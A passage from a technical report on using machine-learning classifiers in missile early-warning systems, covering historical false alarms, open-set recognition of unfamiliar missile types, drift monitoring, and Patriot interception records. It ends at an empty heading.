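Petrov doubted the report partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and partly because he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars also showed nothing. He was right, but he had relied partly on an assumption about the size of an attack. A detection model with that assumption as a fixed rule would have dismissed any small attack.

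### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected the large, multi-stage rocket, which resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

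Scientists had launched hundreds of research rockets from Andøya before, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger and flew much higher, to about 1,450 kilometres. Past launches were therefore a poor guide to this one. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew, which contributed to their error.

Continued radar tracking limited the alarm by showing within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some think the Russian system did its job by alerting leaders to an unidentified rocket and then standing down. Even if they are right, an alert about a harmless launch reached the president because the launch did not resemble earlier ones. Isar now also launches its orbital rockets from Andøya, so the pattern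 of harmless launches there has changed again.

### A conventional warhead on a large missile, 2024

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, which it called Oreshnik, from its Kapustin Yar test range at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, about 800 kilometres away. The Special Inspector General's report *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* describes it as a conventionally armed intermediate-range ballistic missile. Ukraine's air force at first called it an intercontinental missile, but American officials disputed this the same day. The Pentagon said Russia had based it on the RS-26, an intercontinental design.

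The launch weakened the assumption that a country uses such missiles only to carry nuclear warheads. The weapon released several re-entry vehicles, as a nuclear-armed missile might, and neither satellites nor radars can show what is inside one. A model that had learned to classify any large Russian booster with several warheads as nuclear would have reported a nuclear attack on Ukraine, even if all its measurements were correct.

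Nobody has published evidence that American crews misjudged this launch. The missile's path led to Ukraine, and Russia fired only one. The Pentagon said Russia had notified it shortly before the launch through the two countries' nuclear risk reduction channel, and the Kremlin said it gave 30 minutes' notice. Russia said it had no duty to give notice because the 1988 agreement covers only strategic missiles. Thirty minutes might be enough time to tell a watch crew what to expect, but it is far too short to change a model's training data. If a model reports the booster type and path and labels the payload "unknown", a conventional launch of this kind will not make its output wrong.

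### How numbers and novelty add false alarms

A calculation shows why unfamiliar rockets deserve more attention than their share of launches. Suppose a model mistakes one harmless launch in 10,000 for an attack, an error rate p of 0.0001. Over N harmless launches, the expected number of false alarms is Np. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − e^(−Np).

| Harmless launches in a year | Error rate | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
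|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5,000 familiar | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50 unfamiliar | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5,000 familiar and 50 unfamiliar | Both rates | 1.0 | 63% |

When familiar launches rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a year, the expected number of false alarms rises from one in ten years to one in two years. Adding fifty flights of a new rocket, only 1% of all launches, doubles that rate to one a year. Both error rates are illustrative because no government publishes real ones. A false alarm here means a wrong output from one model, which operators would still check against radar and other evidence before it reached a president.

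Engineers would struggle to confirm either error rate from launch records. To show with 95% confidence that the model errs on no more than one in 10,000 familiar launches, they would need about 30,000 launches without a mistake, which would take six years at 5,000 a year. If the model correctly handled all 50 of the new rocket's flights in the first year, they could conclude only that its error rate on that rocket was below about 6%, so they could not tell whether it was one in 100 or one in 10,000.

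The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that false launches occur independently. In 1983 a single cause produced five within minutes. Five false launches together once every ten years average 0.5 a year, the same as one every two years, but they look much more like an attack. Engineers should therefore track both how often false alarms occur and how often they occur together.

### What more launches can teach a model

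Launches that create more chances for error also supply real signatures, which are badly needed for the library. Iran's attacks tested crews and software in a way that no exercise could fully reproduce. Space Force General Schiess said there was "latency" in the April 2024 warnings, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. The Space Force was already trying out its new FORGE ground system during that attack. Afterwards, it built new training scenarios and upgraded software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. During the second attack, in October 2024, one crew cut processing times by more than 38%, according to Ayre.

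These are the Space Force's own claims about crews, procedures and software in general, and they do not show that anyone retrained a learned model. The improvement is still plausible because real launches involve clouds, odd viewing angles and failed missiles that a simulation may leave out. But the new data cover mostly shorter-range missiles, and 1,400 launches of a few types from the same regions provide much less information than 1,400 independent examples would.

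The risk is that the model will learn to treat large salvos as routine. Most missile launches have been single events, but the number of missiles fired together has grown since Iran attacked American forces in Iraq in January 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. Every large salvo since then would enter the training data labeled "not an attack on the United States".

Suppose 90% of nuclear attacks would begin with more than 50 launches in ten minutes, but only one in 10,000 harmless episodes does. Seeing a salvo that large then multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,000. If wars raise the share of harmless episodes with such salvos to one in 100, seeing one multiplies the odds by only 90. The lower figure is sensible for a salvo from western Iran, but using it for one from Russian silo fields would be a serious mistake, because nobody has ever recorded a harmless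 salvo of that size there.

It is better to keep the wartime data, train the model to interpret the size of a salvo together with its launch area, booster type and direction, and limit how much weight any single war carries in training. Deleting the data would remove this problem, but it would lose the best new evidence in the library. Engineers can check the result by simulating the same large salvo from a Russian silo field before and after they add the wartime data. If the model's estimated probability of an attack falls sharply, the model has wrongly applied patterns from Iran's missiles to Russia's.

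## Flagging missile types absent from the training data

An ordinary classifier assigns every missile to one of the classes in its training data, so it cannot flag a new type. Open-set recognition adds the option "none of the known classes". Researchers have tested it on radar and infrared images of military vehicles, but hardly at all on missiles.

### Why a new missile gets a familiar label

Most neural networks give each known class a score, then turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

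P(class j) = e^(vⱼ) / Σ e^(vᵢ),

where vⱼ is the score for class j and the sum runs over all the known classes. One of those classes always comes out on top. Engineers might hope that a new missile would get a low probability for every class, so that they could reject any event whose top probability fell below 90%, say. But softmax measures how much better one known class fits than the others, and one class can fit much better than the rest while fitting badly.

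Suppose a model tells two North Korean missiles apart by burn time alone. The Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds and the Hwasong-15 for about 289, so the model puts its boundary at 230. It gives each missile type a score, and the gap between the two scores grows by 0.1 for each second away from the boundary. A real Hwasong-18 has a gap of 6, which gives a 99.8% probability that it is a Hwasong-18. A new booster that is absent from the training data and burns for 50 seconds has a gap of 18, which gives a probability of only about one in 66 million that it is not a Hwasong-18. The model is therefore more confident in its wrong label for the new booster than in its correct label for the Hwasong-18. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes the same effect in support vector machines, whose confidence also grows with distance from the boundary.

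The effect also appears with real sensor data. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) describes a classifier trained at the Air Force Research Laboratory on 25 radar images of each of seven vehicle types. Inkawhich then gave it images of random noise. AUROC here is the chance that the classifier is more confident about a randomly chosen image of a known vehicle than about a randomly chosen noise image. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. This classifier scored 21%, so it was usually more confident about the noise.

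### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem its first formal definition in 2013. They called the region far from all the training examples "open space", and defined open-space risk as the share of a class's accepted region that lies there. In Mahdavi and Carvalho's account, the risk for one class is

R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where f(x) is positive where the classifier accepts x as a member of the class. O is the open space, and S covers both O and the region around the training examples. Training then minimises R + λE, where E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts.

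In the burn-time example, the model accepts any burn time from 0 to 230 seconds as a Hwasong-18. If the training examples lie between 160 and 180 seconds, and only that range counts as close to them, 210 of the 230 accepted seconds are open space and the risk is 91%. Accepting only 150 to 190 seconds would cut the risk to 50%. The model would then reject the fast-burning booster, but it would also reject a Hwasong-18 that burned for 195 seconds.

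The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance from the training examples or which features to use. These choices matter because a new booster launched from an old base may be far from the examples in burn time but close to them in location and heading.

### How OpenMax works

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed OpenMax, the best-known method for neural networks. It replaces softmax in an already trained network.

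1. Run each training example through the network and record its scores for all the classes, just before softmax. This list of scores is the example's activation vector.
2. For each class, average the activation vectors of the examples that the network classified correctly.
3. Measure how far each of those examples lies from its class average.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances in each class. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. The fitted curve gives the probability w that an event at distance d is too far out to belong to the class: w = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ are the fitted values.
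5. For a new event, calculate w for the highest-scoring classes and multiply each of their scores by 1 − aw. The weight a is near one for the top class and smaller for those ranked below it.
6. Add up everything removed from the scores and give the total to a new class, "unknown". Then apply softmax to all the classes, including this one.
7. Reject the event if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a set threshold.

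(The weight printed in the paper's algorithm runs the other way and would penalise events close to the average. This must be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's own description.)

Suppose three missile types get scores of 8, 4 and 2. Softmax gives the first a probability of 98%. With a = 1, OpenMax revises only the top score. If the event is so far from the first type's average that w is 0.9, OpenMax lowers that type's score from 8 to 0.8 and gives the remaining 7.2 to "unknown", which then has a probability of 95%. If w is only 0.3, the first type keeps a score of 5.6 and remains the answer, at 79%.

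Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the network's 1,000 known categories, 15,000 from 360 categories absent from its training data, and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool it. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best simple threshold on softmax probability, a gain of 4.3 percentage points.

OpenMax is unlikely to reject a close variant of a known class. Bendale and Boult give the example of a new kind of shark, which produces nearly the same scores as the sharks in the training data. A modified SS-18 could be just as hard to separate from older ones. OpenMax also needs plenty of data. The categories it was tested on had roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training images each, whereas a missile with twelve recorded flights doesn't supply even 20 distances for the Weibull fit. Simulated flights could supply more, but the curve would then describe the simulation's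 variation, which might be larger or smaller than the real missile's.

### Other ways to measure unfamiliarity

| Approach | What it uses | Main weakness for missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The top softmax probability | It can rise as an event gets further from the training data |
| Distance | How far the event lies from the nearest class average | Engineers need many flights to estimate each class's spread |
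| Energy | The overall size of the scores | A new missile can still score highly for a known class |
| Density | How common such readings are among known events | The result depends on how engineers record the features |
| Outlier exposure | Extra training on unrelated data | It mainly covers the kinds of outlier that engineers supplied |

The usual distance method, called Mahalanobis distance, measures each difference against the normal spread of the class. If burn times typically vary by 5 seconds and burnout speeds by 0.1 kilometres per second, an event that differs by 10 seconds and 0.3 kilometres per second is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, units away. (The full formula also allows for features that vary together.)

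Energy methods use the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards. An event with scores of 8, 4 and 2 gets the same softmax probabilities as one with scores of 3, −1 and −3, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The energy, −log Σ e^(vᵢ), is −8.0 for the first event and −3.0 for the second. A detector that flags high energies could therefore flag the second event, which has a lower score for every class.

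Density methods estimate how probable an event's readings are among known events, and flag the least probable. But recording brightness on a logarithmic scale can change how events rank, even though the missiles are the same.

*Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) traces open-set recognition from early methods based on extreme values, through OpenMax, to generating artificial unknowns for training. Older methods are still in use. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), for example, adapts OpenMax to recognise drones by their radio signals. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) proposes another way to reduce overconfidence on unknown classes, ten years after OpenMax. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists rejecting unknowns while still accurately estimating the probabilities of known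 classes as a continuing challenge.

### Experiments with military sensors

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-documented infrared experiment. It used the DSIAC set, a public collection of visible and thermal images of eight types of vehicle, including pickup trucks, T-72 tanks and BTR-70 troop carriers. Each of three random splits treated five types as known and three as unknown. The method first picks the closest known type. A second classifier, trained only to recognise that type, then decides whether to accept the match.

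On thermal images from all ranges combined, the method reached an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 92.0% for a simple confidence threshold and 90.8% for OpenMax. Those differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The method had a larger lead in accuracy, which counts both correctly identified types and correct rejections, with 86.4% against 78.1% for the threshold and 81.4% for OpenMax.

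The AUROC of Safaei and colleagues' method fell from 96.3% at one kilometre to 87.5% at three, where the vehicles filled fewer pixels. A model that works from the single bright spot a warning satellite records has no shape to use.

Scherreik and Rigling held out vehicle classes from infrared images in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (2015), before Safaei and colleagues published what they believed was the first open-set study in automatic target recognition. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (2024), Warner and Patel applied the 2022 method to satellite pictures of ships and found that it identified unknown images better than OpenMax did.

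*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) is the most instructive radar study. Lee and Kim trained a network on five of the ten military vehicles in MSTAR, a public set of radar images, and used the other five as unknowns. In one test the unknown vehicles were a bulldozer, a truck, two tanks and an anti-aircraft gun. Then they swapped the known and unknown groups.

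| Study and method | Known classes | Unknown classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safaei and colleagues, own method, thermal images | 5 | 3 | 93% |
| Inkawhich, outlier exposure, 25 images per class | 7 | 3 | 84% |
| Lee and Kim, Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 5 | 91% |
| Lee and Kim, Mahalanobis distance, groups swapped | 5 | 5 | 45% |
| Lee and Kim, OpenMax | 5 | 5 | 74% |
| Lee and Kim, OpenMax, groups swapped | 5 | 5 | 62% |

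The Mahalanobis detector was the better method in the first test but the worse one after the swap. With its threshold fixed in advance, it caught 80% of the unknown vehicles in the first test and 9% in the second. Lee and Kim's modification raised the detector's AUROC in the second test to 63%, but lowered it in the first from 91% to 87%. An engineer who had run only the first test would have been fairly confident in choosing Mahalanobis distance.

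Small training sets also make it harder to flag unknown types. When Lee and Kim cut the training data from 1,784 images to 90, the AUROC of OpenMax fell from 85% to 55%. The smaller set had between 12 and 35 images per vehicle, which is about the number of flights a well-observed missile has made.

Inkawhich's study shows that how well a classifier flags unknown inputs depends on which unknowns it is tested on. He retrained his classifier with outlier exposure, using about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, mostly of ships, to train it to give low-confidence predictions for anything unrelated to its task. Its AUROC rose from 21% to 99.5% on random noise and from 22% to 96% on handwritten digits, but only from 82% to 84% on three real vehicles held out from the same collection. With one training image per class instead of 25, its AUROC on those vehicles was only 56%.

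The evidence on ballistic targets is much more limited. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a large literature on recognizing missiles by radar, but much of that literature concerns choosing among known classes. For example, *Micro-motion Forms Classification of Space Cone-shaped Target Based on Convolution Neural Network* (Xu, Yin and Dong, 2020) sorts the simulated motion of a cone into four kinds.

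The closest test of an unknown class seems to be the laboratory experiment by Persico and colleagues, in which the best method usually rejected a model of a spent booster as unknown after ten seconds of data. *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2022) addresses the more realistic problem of unknown targets that resemble known ones, but it uses simulated signatures. No public experiment appears to have tested any of these methods on the infrared plume of a missile type left out of training.

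### Whether the held-out classes were different enough

A new missile might be easier or harder to recognise as new than a vehicle type held out of training. A fast-burning booster probably differs more from existing missiles than a T-72 does from a T-62. A new version of an old missile may differ less, and a satellite launcher carrying an orbital weapon may look just like an ordinary satellite launch until its payload brakes.

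The vehicle tests are also unusually clean because the known and unknown vehicles come from the same collections, with the same sensors and similar backgrounds, so a detector can only succeed by responding to the vehicle itself. A new missile is likely to arrive with other changes, such as a new base or an unusual viewing angle. These changes would help the detector flag the new missile, but they would also make it flag a familiar missile launched from the new base. Inkawhich found such a trade-off between detecting unknown inputs and recognising known ones under changed conditions. Engineers want the model to ignore a new angle but flag a new motor, and it may not be able to learn from the training data which changes matter.

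A better test would follow the order in which missiles appeared. Engineers could train a model on every missile that had flown by the end of 2022 and test it on the Hwasong-18, which first flew in April 2023. They could repeat this for each new missile in the library. Each test would have only a few flights, but the unknown missiles would differ from the known ones as much as new missiles have in the past.

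Better features for ordinary classification may help too. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compares several methods on MSTAR, with seven known vehicles and three unknown. The methods that classified known vehicles well also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones.

### Why no detector catches every unknown

Any detector divides the possible readings into those it accepts and those it flags. Let F be the share of familiar events that it flags, and D the share of events from some new type. Let V be the total variation distance between the two types' signatures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of readings. Since the flagged readings are one such set,

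D ≤ F + V.

If a new weapon looks exactly like a familiar rocket, V is zero and the detector flags it no more often than it flags the rocket. With V at 0.1 and F at 0.2%, no detector using the same readings can catch more than 10.2% of the new weapons. This limit would apply to the boost phase of China's 2021 test, if RUSI is right that a Long March rocket carried the weapon. Engineers could exceed the limit only by adding evidence that distinguishes the two, such as the launch site or a later braking burn. An opponent might also deliberately design a weapon to look like a familiar rocket.

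Even when a new missile looks different from familiar ones, the best detector depends on what the missile looks like. A detector catches the most examples of one new type at a fixed false-flag rate by flagging the readings that are most common for that type relative to familiar events. A different new type requires flagging different readings, and keeping the false-flag rate low makes it hard to cover both. Lee and Kim's swapped test shows the same difficulty in practice.

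### How many flags operators can handle

A detector that misses few unknowns may also flag many familiar launches. Suppose a warning centre records 5,000 familiar launches a year. A common way to choose the threshold, which Lee and Kim mention, is to set it so that 95% of the training data pass. If the same proportion holds in service, the detector will wrongly flag 5% of familiar launches, or 250 a year. If analysts can properly investigate only 10 false flags a year, the rate must be

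10 / 5,000 = 0.2%.

Developers should therefore report how many unknowns the detector catches at 0.2%. AUROC doesn't show this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more alerts than analysts could review.

AUROC converts roughly into the share of unknowns caught if the scores of known and unknown events follow normal distributions with equal spread. If their averages are δ standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of unknowns caught is Φ(δ − z), where z is 1.645 for a false-flag rate of 5% and 2.878 for 0.2%.

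| Published result | AUROC | Unknowns caught at 250 false flags a year | Unknowns caught at 10 false flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safaei and colleagues, thermal, 1 km | 96% | 81% | 36% |
| Safaei and colleagues, thermal, all ranges | 93% | 67% | 21% |
| Inkawhich, held-out vehicles | 84% | 41% | 7% |

The last two columns are estimates, and real scores may not follow normal distributions, especially in the tails, which matter most here. But they show how a detector with a high AUROC could miss four out of five new missiles at a workable threshold.

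The rate must also apply to whole launches. If the detector looks at a missile 13 times and flags it when any one look exceeds the threshold, a false-flag rate of 0.2% per look becomes 1 − 0.998¹³, or 2.6%, per launch if the errors are independent. That would produce about 128 false flags a year instead of 10.

False flags would still outnumber correct ones. If five launches a year involve new types and the detector catches 21% of them, analysts would see about one correct flag for every ten false ones. At the looser threshold, they would see about three correct flags for every 250 false ones. The false-flag rate is easy to check. By the same rule of three as for miss rates, if about 1,500 familiar launches produced no flags, the centre could be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, provided the launches are independent. The centre would record that many launches in less than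 four months.

### What should follow an "unknown" result

An "unknown" result concerns only the missile's type. The satellites still measure its launch point, heading and speed, so the model should report these as usual and keep the missile in the count of boosters. The model should widen its estimate of the target area, because it cannot assume a familiar burn time. None of this should delay the first report.

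A warning model can also give more detail than "unknown". *Radar HRRP Open Set Recognition Using Hierarchical Prototype Learning* (2024) describes a radar method that arranges known classes in a hierarchy and indicates how an unknown target relates to them. A model built this way could report "large solid-fuelled booster, type unknown", which is more useful to operators and harder to misread.

Bendale and Boult suggest that when a model rejects an input, the system could bring in other kinds of sensor or ask a person to label it. For a missile, operators would check launch notices, direct radars to the object and pass the recordings to intelligence analysts. Since the reported type determines which actions follow, Strategic Command's procedures would also need to specify actions for "type unknown". Otherwise, a hurried operator may enter the closest known type without the warning that it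 is a poor match.

Treating every unknown as hostile would be dangerous because many new rockets are harmless. The first flights of Skyroot's and Isar's rockets would both have raised an alarm, as the Norwegian research rocket did in 1995. Treating unknowns as harmless is no better, because a new weapon would then escape attention and a country planning a surprise attack would have a reason to use one.

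The flag is only weak evidence of an attack. Suppose 1% of harmless launches and 10% of missiles in an attack are new types, and the detector flags 21% of new types and 0.2% of familiar ones. It will flag 0.41% of the harmless launches and 2.3% of the attacking missiles, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by about 5.6. A one-in-a-million chance would rise to about six in a million. The launch site, the heading and the number of missiles would normally change the odds far more.

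If analysts still cannot identify the missile after the event, they can store its recordings in the signature library as a separate entry labelled "unidentified", with the date and launch site. If the same missile type flies again, the model can then match it to the first flight.

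## Noticing that performance has fallen and finding the cause

A model can get worse across thousands of launches even if no single launch looks strange enough to be flagged as "unknown". Engineers look for this with drift monitoring, regularly comparing the model's recent data and results with those from its training and testing. They can compare the inputs, watch the outputs, or score the model on events whose true labels they know. All three methods work much better for harmless launches than for attacks.

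### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

A two-sample test estimates how often two sets of measurements would differ this much by chance if both came from the same distribution. The best known is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each set, engineers plot F(x), the share of measurements at or below each value x, and find the largest gap between the two curves:

KS = max |F_recent(x) − F_training(x)|.

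If two large samples of sizes n and m come from the same distribution, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions will exceed about 1.36 √((n + m)/nm) less than 5% of the time. If the training data contain 5,000 launches and there were 400 last month, that threshold is 0.07.

A new missile that makes up a fraction ε of recent launches can widen the gap by at most ε, so a single flight can change it by only 0.0025. The missile would have to supply roughly 7% of the month's launches, or 28 flights, before the test was likely to respond. The test suits gradual changes in the benign background, and the centre still needs open-set recognition to flag the first flight of a new weapon.

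Engineers usually test each feature of a launch, such as burn time, brightness or heading, separately for changes. If they test 20 independent features every month with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, they will get at least one false alarm in 64% of months when nothing has changed. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a software library that checks machine-learning data, describes two corrections. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm, here by testing each feature at 0.25%. The other limits the proportion of false alarms among the flagged features, so it catches more real changes but also raises more false alarms.

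Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features relate to each other. VentureBeat's *Five signs data drift is already undermining your security models* gives the example of network traffic in which volume and packet size are normally linked, but the link disappears. A fast-burn booster could cause the same problem. Its 50-second burn would be fairly ordinary for a short-range missile and its final speed ordinary for an intercontinental one, so only the combination would be new.

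Input tests can flag a change that doesn't hurt the model's performance. The population stability index, which VentureBeat also describes, measures the size of a shift. Engineers sort the measurements into bins and add up (p − q) ln(p/q), where p is a bin's recent share and q its share in training. If a war raises short-range missiles from 10% of launches to 30%, the index is 0.27. Many practitioners treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, yet the model may classify all of those missiles correctly.

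The tests can also give no warning when only the correct label changes, as may have happened when Russia began firing air defence missiles at ground targets.

### Watching the outputs

Engineers can also track how often the model predicts each class, how often it outputs "unknown" and how confident it is, none of which requires labels. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy, so a drop from 97% to 90% would suggest about seven more errors in every hundred launches.

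Estimating performance from a model's average confidence is least reliable after the data change. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, a study of software that detects network intrusions, notes that the probabilities become less accurate after such a change and that overall figures hide the results for rare classes. An overconfident wrong label for a new missile would raise the average confidence. Outputs can also change for good reasons, since a war should increase the number of missile reports.

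### Scoring the model on labelled events

Analysts can measure the model's performance directly only on labelled events. After a launch, they can use notices, radar tracks, news reports and sometimes wreckage to establish what flew, then compare that with the model's answer. They should label a random sample of events as well as the ones the model flagged, because reviewing only flagged events will find false alarms but no misses.

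Labels accumulate slowly for the missiles that matter most. Suppose the model's accuracy on one missile type falls from 95% to 85%. Engineers using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 44 labelled flights to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. In a war, satellites might record that many flights of a short-range missile within days or weeks. Recording 44 flights of an intercontinental missile that flies three times a year would take almost 15 years.

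None of these methods directly measures whether a model has become worse at detecting nuclear attacks, because there are no attacks to count. Engineers can test the software at intervals with simulated attacks. A falling score would reveal a fault, but a model could keep a steady score and still miss kinds of attack that the engineers hadn't imagined.

### Interception is not detection

The closest observed case is theatre missile defence, in which an opponent changes real missiles and the defenders see the results within hours. It is an imperfect substitute because interception requires more than detection. A battery also has to be within reach of the missile's target, have an interceptor ready, track the missile, predict its path and hit it.

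A falling interception rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that any model is out of date. Suppose batteries cover 70% of the places under attack, have interceptors ready 80% of the time, and hit 65% of the missiles they fire at. They will intercept 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65, or about 36%, of all the missiles. If interceptors run short and are ready only 40% of the time, the rate falls to about 18%, even though the radars and software work as before.

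### Iraq's modified Scuds, 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles with longer fuel tanks and lighter warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia. These changes increased the missiles' range but also made them re-enter the atmosphere faster, and many broke up on the way down. A warhead might then spiral towards the ground among pieces of its missile.

Patriot, an American air defence system, had recently been adapted to hit ballistic missiles, and its software was designed for an intact target on a predictable path. Iraq's missiles broke up in flight, and the debris acted somewhat like decoys, although Iraq probably did not intend this. American infrared satellites still detected the launches, which shows that detection can continue while interception fails.

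How badly the Patriot failed against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War is still in dispute. The US Army first claimed success in about 80% of Patriot engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then lowered the figures to 70% and 40%. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that only about 9% of engagements were backed by the strongest evidence that a warhead had been destroyed. Theodore Postol and George Lewis, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and concluded that the true rate might be close to zero.

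Patriot's defenders replied, with some justification, that television cameras were too slow to show a hit. At 30 frames a second, two missiles closing at 3 kilometres per second move 100 metres closer between frames. The auditors' 9% also counts only well-supported cases, so it is not an estimate of the success rate. Even so, the Army's figures were probably much too high, and RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 commentary, calls Patriot's performance in the war unsatisfactory. Better records might have settled the dispute, but American commanders had chosen not to use data recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down.

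A software error unrelated to how the Scuds behaved caused one failure. On 25 February 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Over about 100 hours of continuous running, a rounding error had put the clock of the Patriot battery there out by about a third of a second. The software therefore looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its real position and discarded the radar contact. Israeli crews had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

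### Russia's Iskander-M and Kinzhal, 2025

Russia attacks Ukraine with the Iskander-M, which has a range of about 500 kilometres, and the related air-launched Kinzhal. In a report to Congress, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025) wrote that Ukraine had "struggled to consistently use Patriot air defense systems" against Russian ballistic missiles. The Inspector General attributed this to Russian improvements, including missiles that now change course and manoeuvre in flight. According to TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, the statement came from the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

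The inspector general gave two examples. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June, and shot down or suppressed seven of 13 missiles on 9 July. These examples are weak evidence of a decline because the report includes no earlier rate for comparison. The July result is also better than Ukraine's long-term average, and the report does not specify whether all 13 missiles were ballistic.

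The sharpest fall came later, when Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles dropped from 37% in August to 6% in September, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses*. The September figure is based on few missiles. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X* counted 108 ballistic missiles in October, 240% more than in September, which implies about 32 that month. If the Financial Times counted the same missiles, 6% represents about two interceptions. Even if those 32 results were independent, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

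RUSI gives the numbers behind its percentages.

| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

A two-proportion test compares the last two rows:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of missiles, and p the rate for both periods combined. This gives z ≈ 3.1. If nothing had changed and every missile were independent, a difference this large would occur about once in 500 comparisons.

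But the missiles' outcomes are not independent. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 summer attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in just six attacks. It shot down 17 of 27 missiles in one of those six and all eight in another. Missiles in the same attack tend to have the same outcome because they go to the same places, and only some places have a Patriot battery with interceptors.

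As with repeated test flights of one missile type, this correlation reduces the effective number of results, so the simple test overstates the evidence. The correction divides z by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between missiles in the same attack and m is the average attack size, weighted towards large attacks. RUSI's summer figures imply that m is at least 6.8. If October's attacks followed a similar pattern, a correlation of 0.5 would cut z from 3.1 to 1.6, and chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in eight.

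The choice of comparison period matters just as much. October's 18% is half the summer rate but slightly above the rate for early 2025, and a test comparing October with early 2025 gives a z of only 0.4. Engineers who had started monitoring in June would have reported a sharp fall in October, but with data from January onward they might have concluded that the summer was the exception.

### Rival explanations for the fall

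RUSI examines three possible causes and does not settle on one. Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path, which reduces drag and speeds up their descent. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile coming down twice as fast could manoeuvre with four times the force. A steeper path also shortens the missile's range, which fits Russia's recent attacks on training sites within 150 to 200 kilometres of territory it controls. However, Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has hit faster missiles in tests, so sharper turns by an Iskander should not defeat it. The older PAC-2 GEM-T, which Ukraine also uses, may be more vulnerable.

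Better decoys are another possibility. The Iskander can carry six in its base, and new software might let them respond faster to the radar in an interceptor's nose. This would explain why officials keep mentioning software upgrades, since a steeper path needs little new code. A Ukrainian air force spokesman also said modified missiles carried radar decoys. RUSI considers the idea plausible but finds no concrete evidence beyond those references to software.

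RUSI is least convinced that Russia is overwhelming the defences with large salvos. Ukraine has faced those since the start of the war, and some readings of the data suggest it does better against larger numbers of Iskanders.

Manoeuvring alone does not easily explain the autumn drop. The Defense Intelligence Agency's statement appeared in August 2025, near the end of Ukraine's best period of the year, so Russia was already using manoeuvring missiles before the drop. For manoeuvring to be the only cause, Russia would have had to improve the missiles again or use them more often. Each explanation would also affect a warning model differently. A steeper path would change the tracks, which input tests might detect, while good decoys could make familiar radar echoes misleading.

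### The record in 2026

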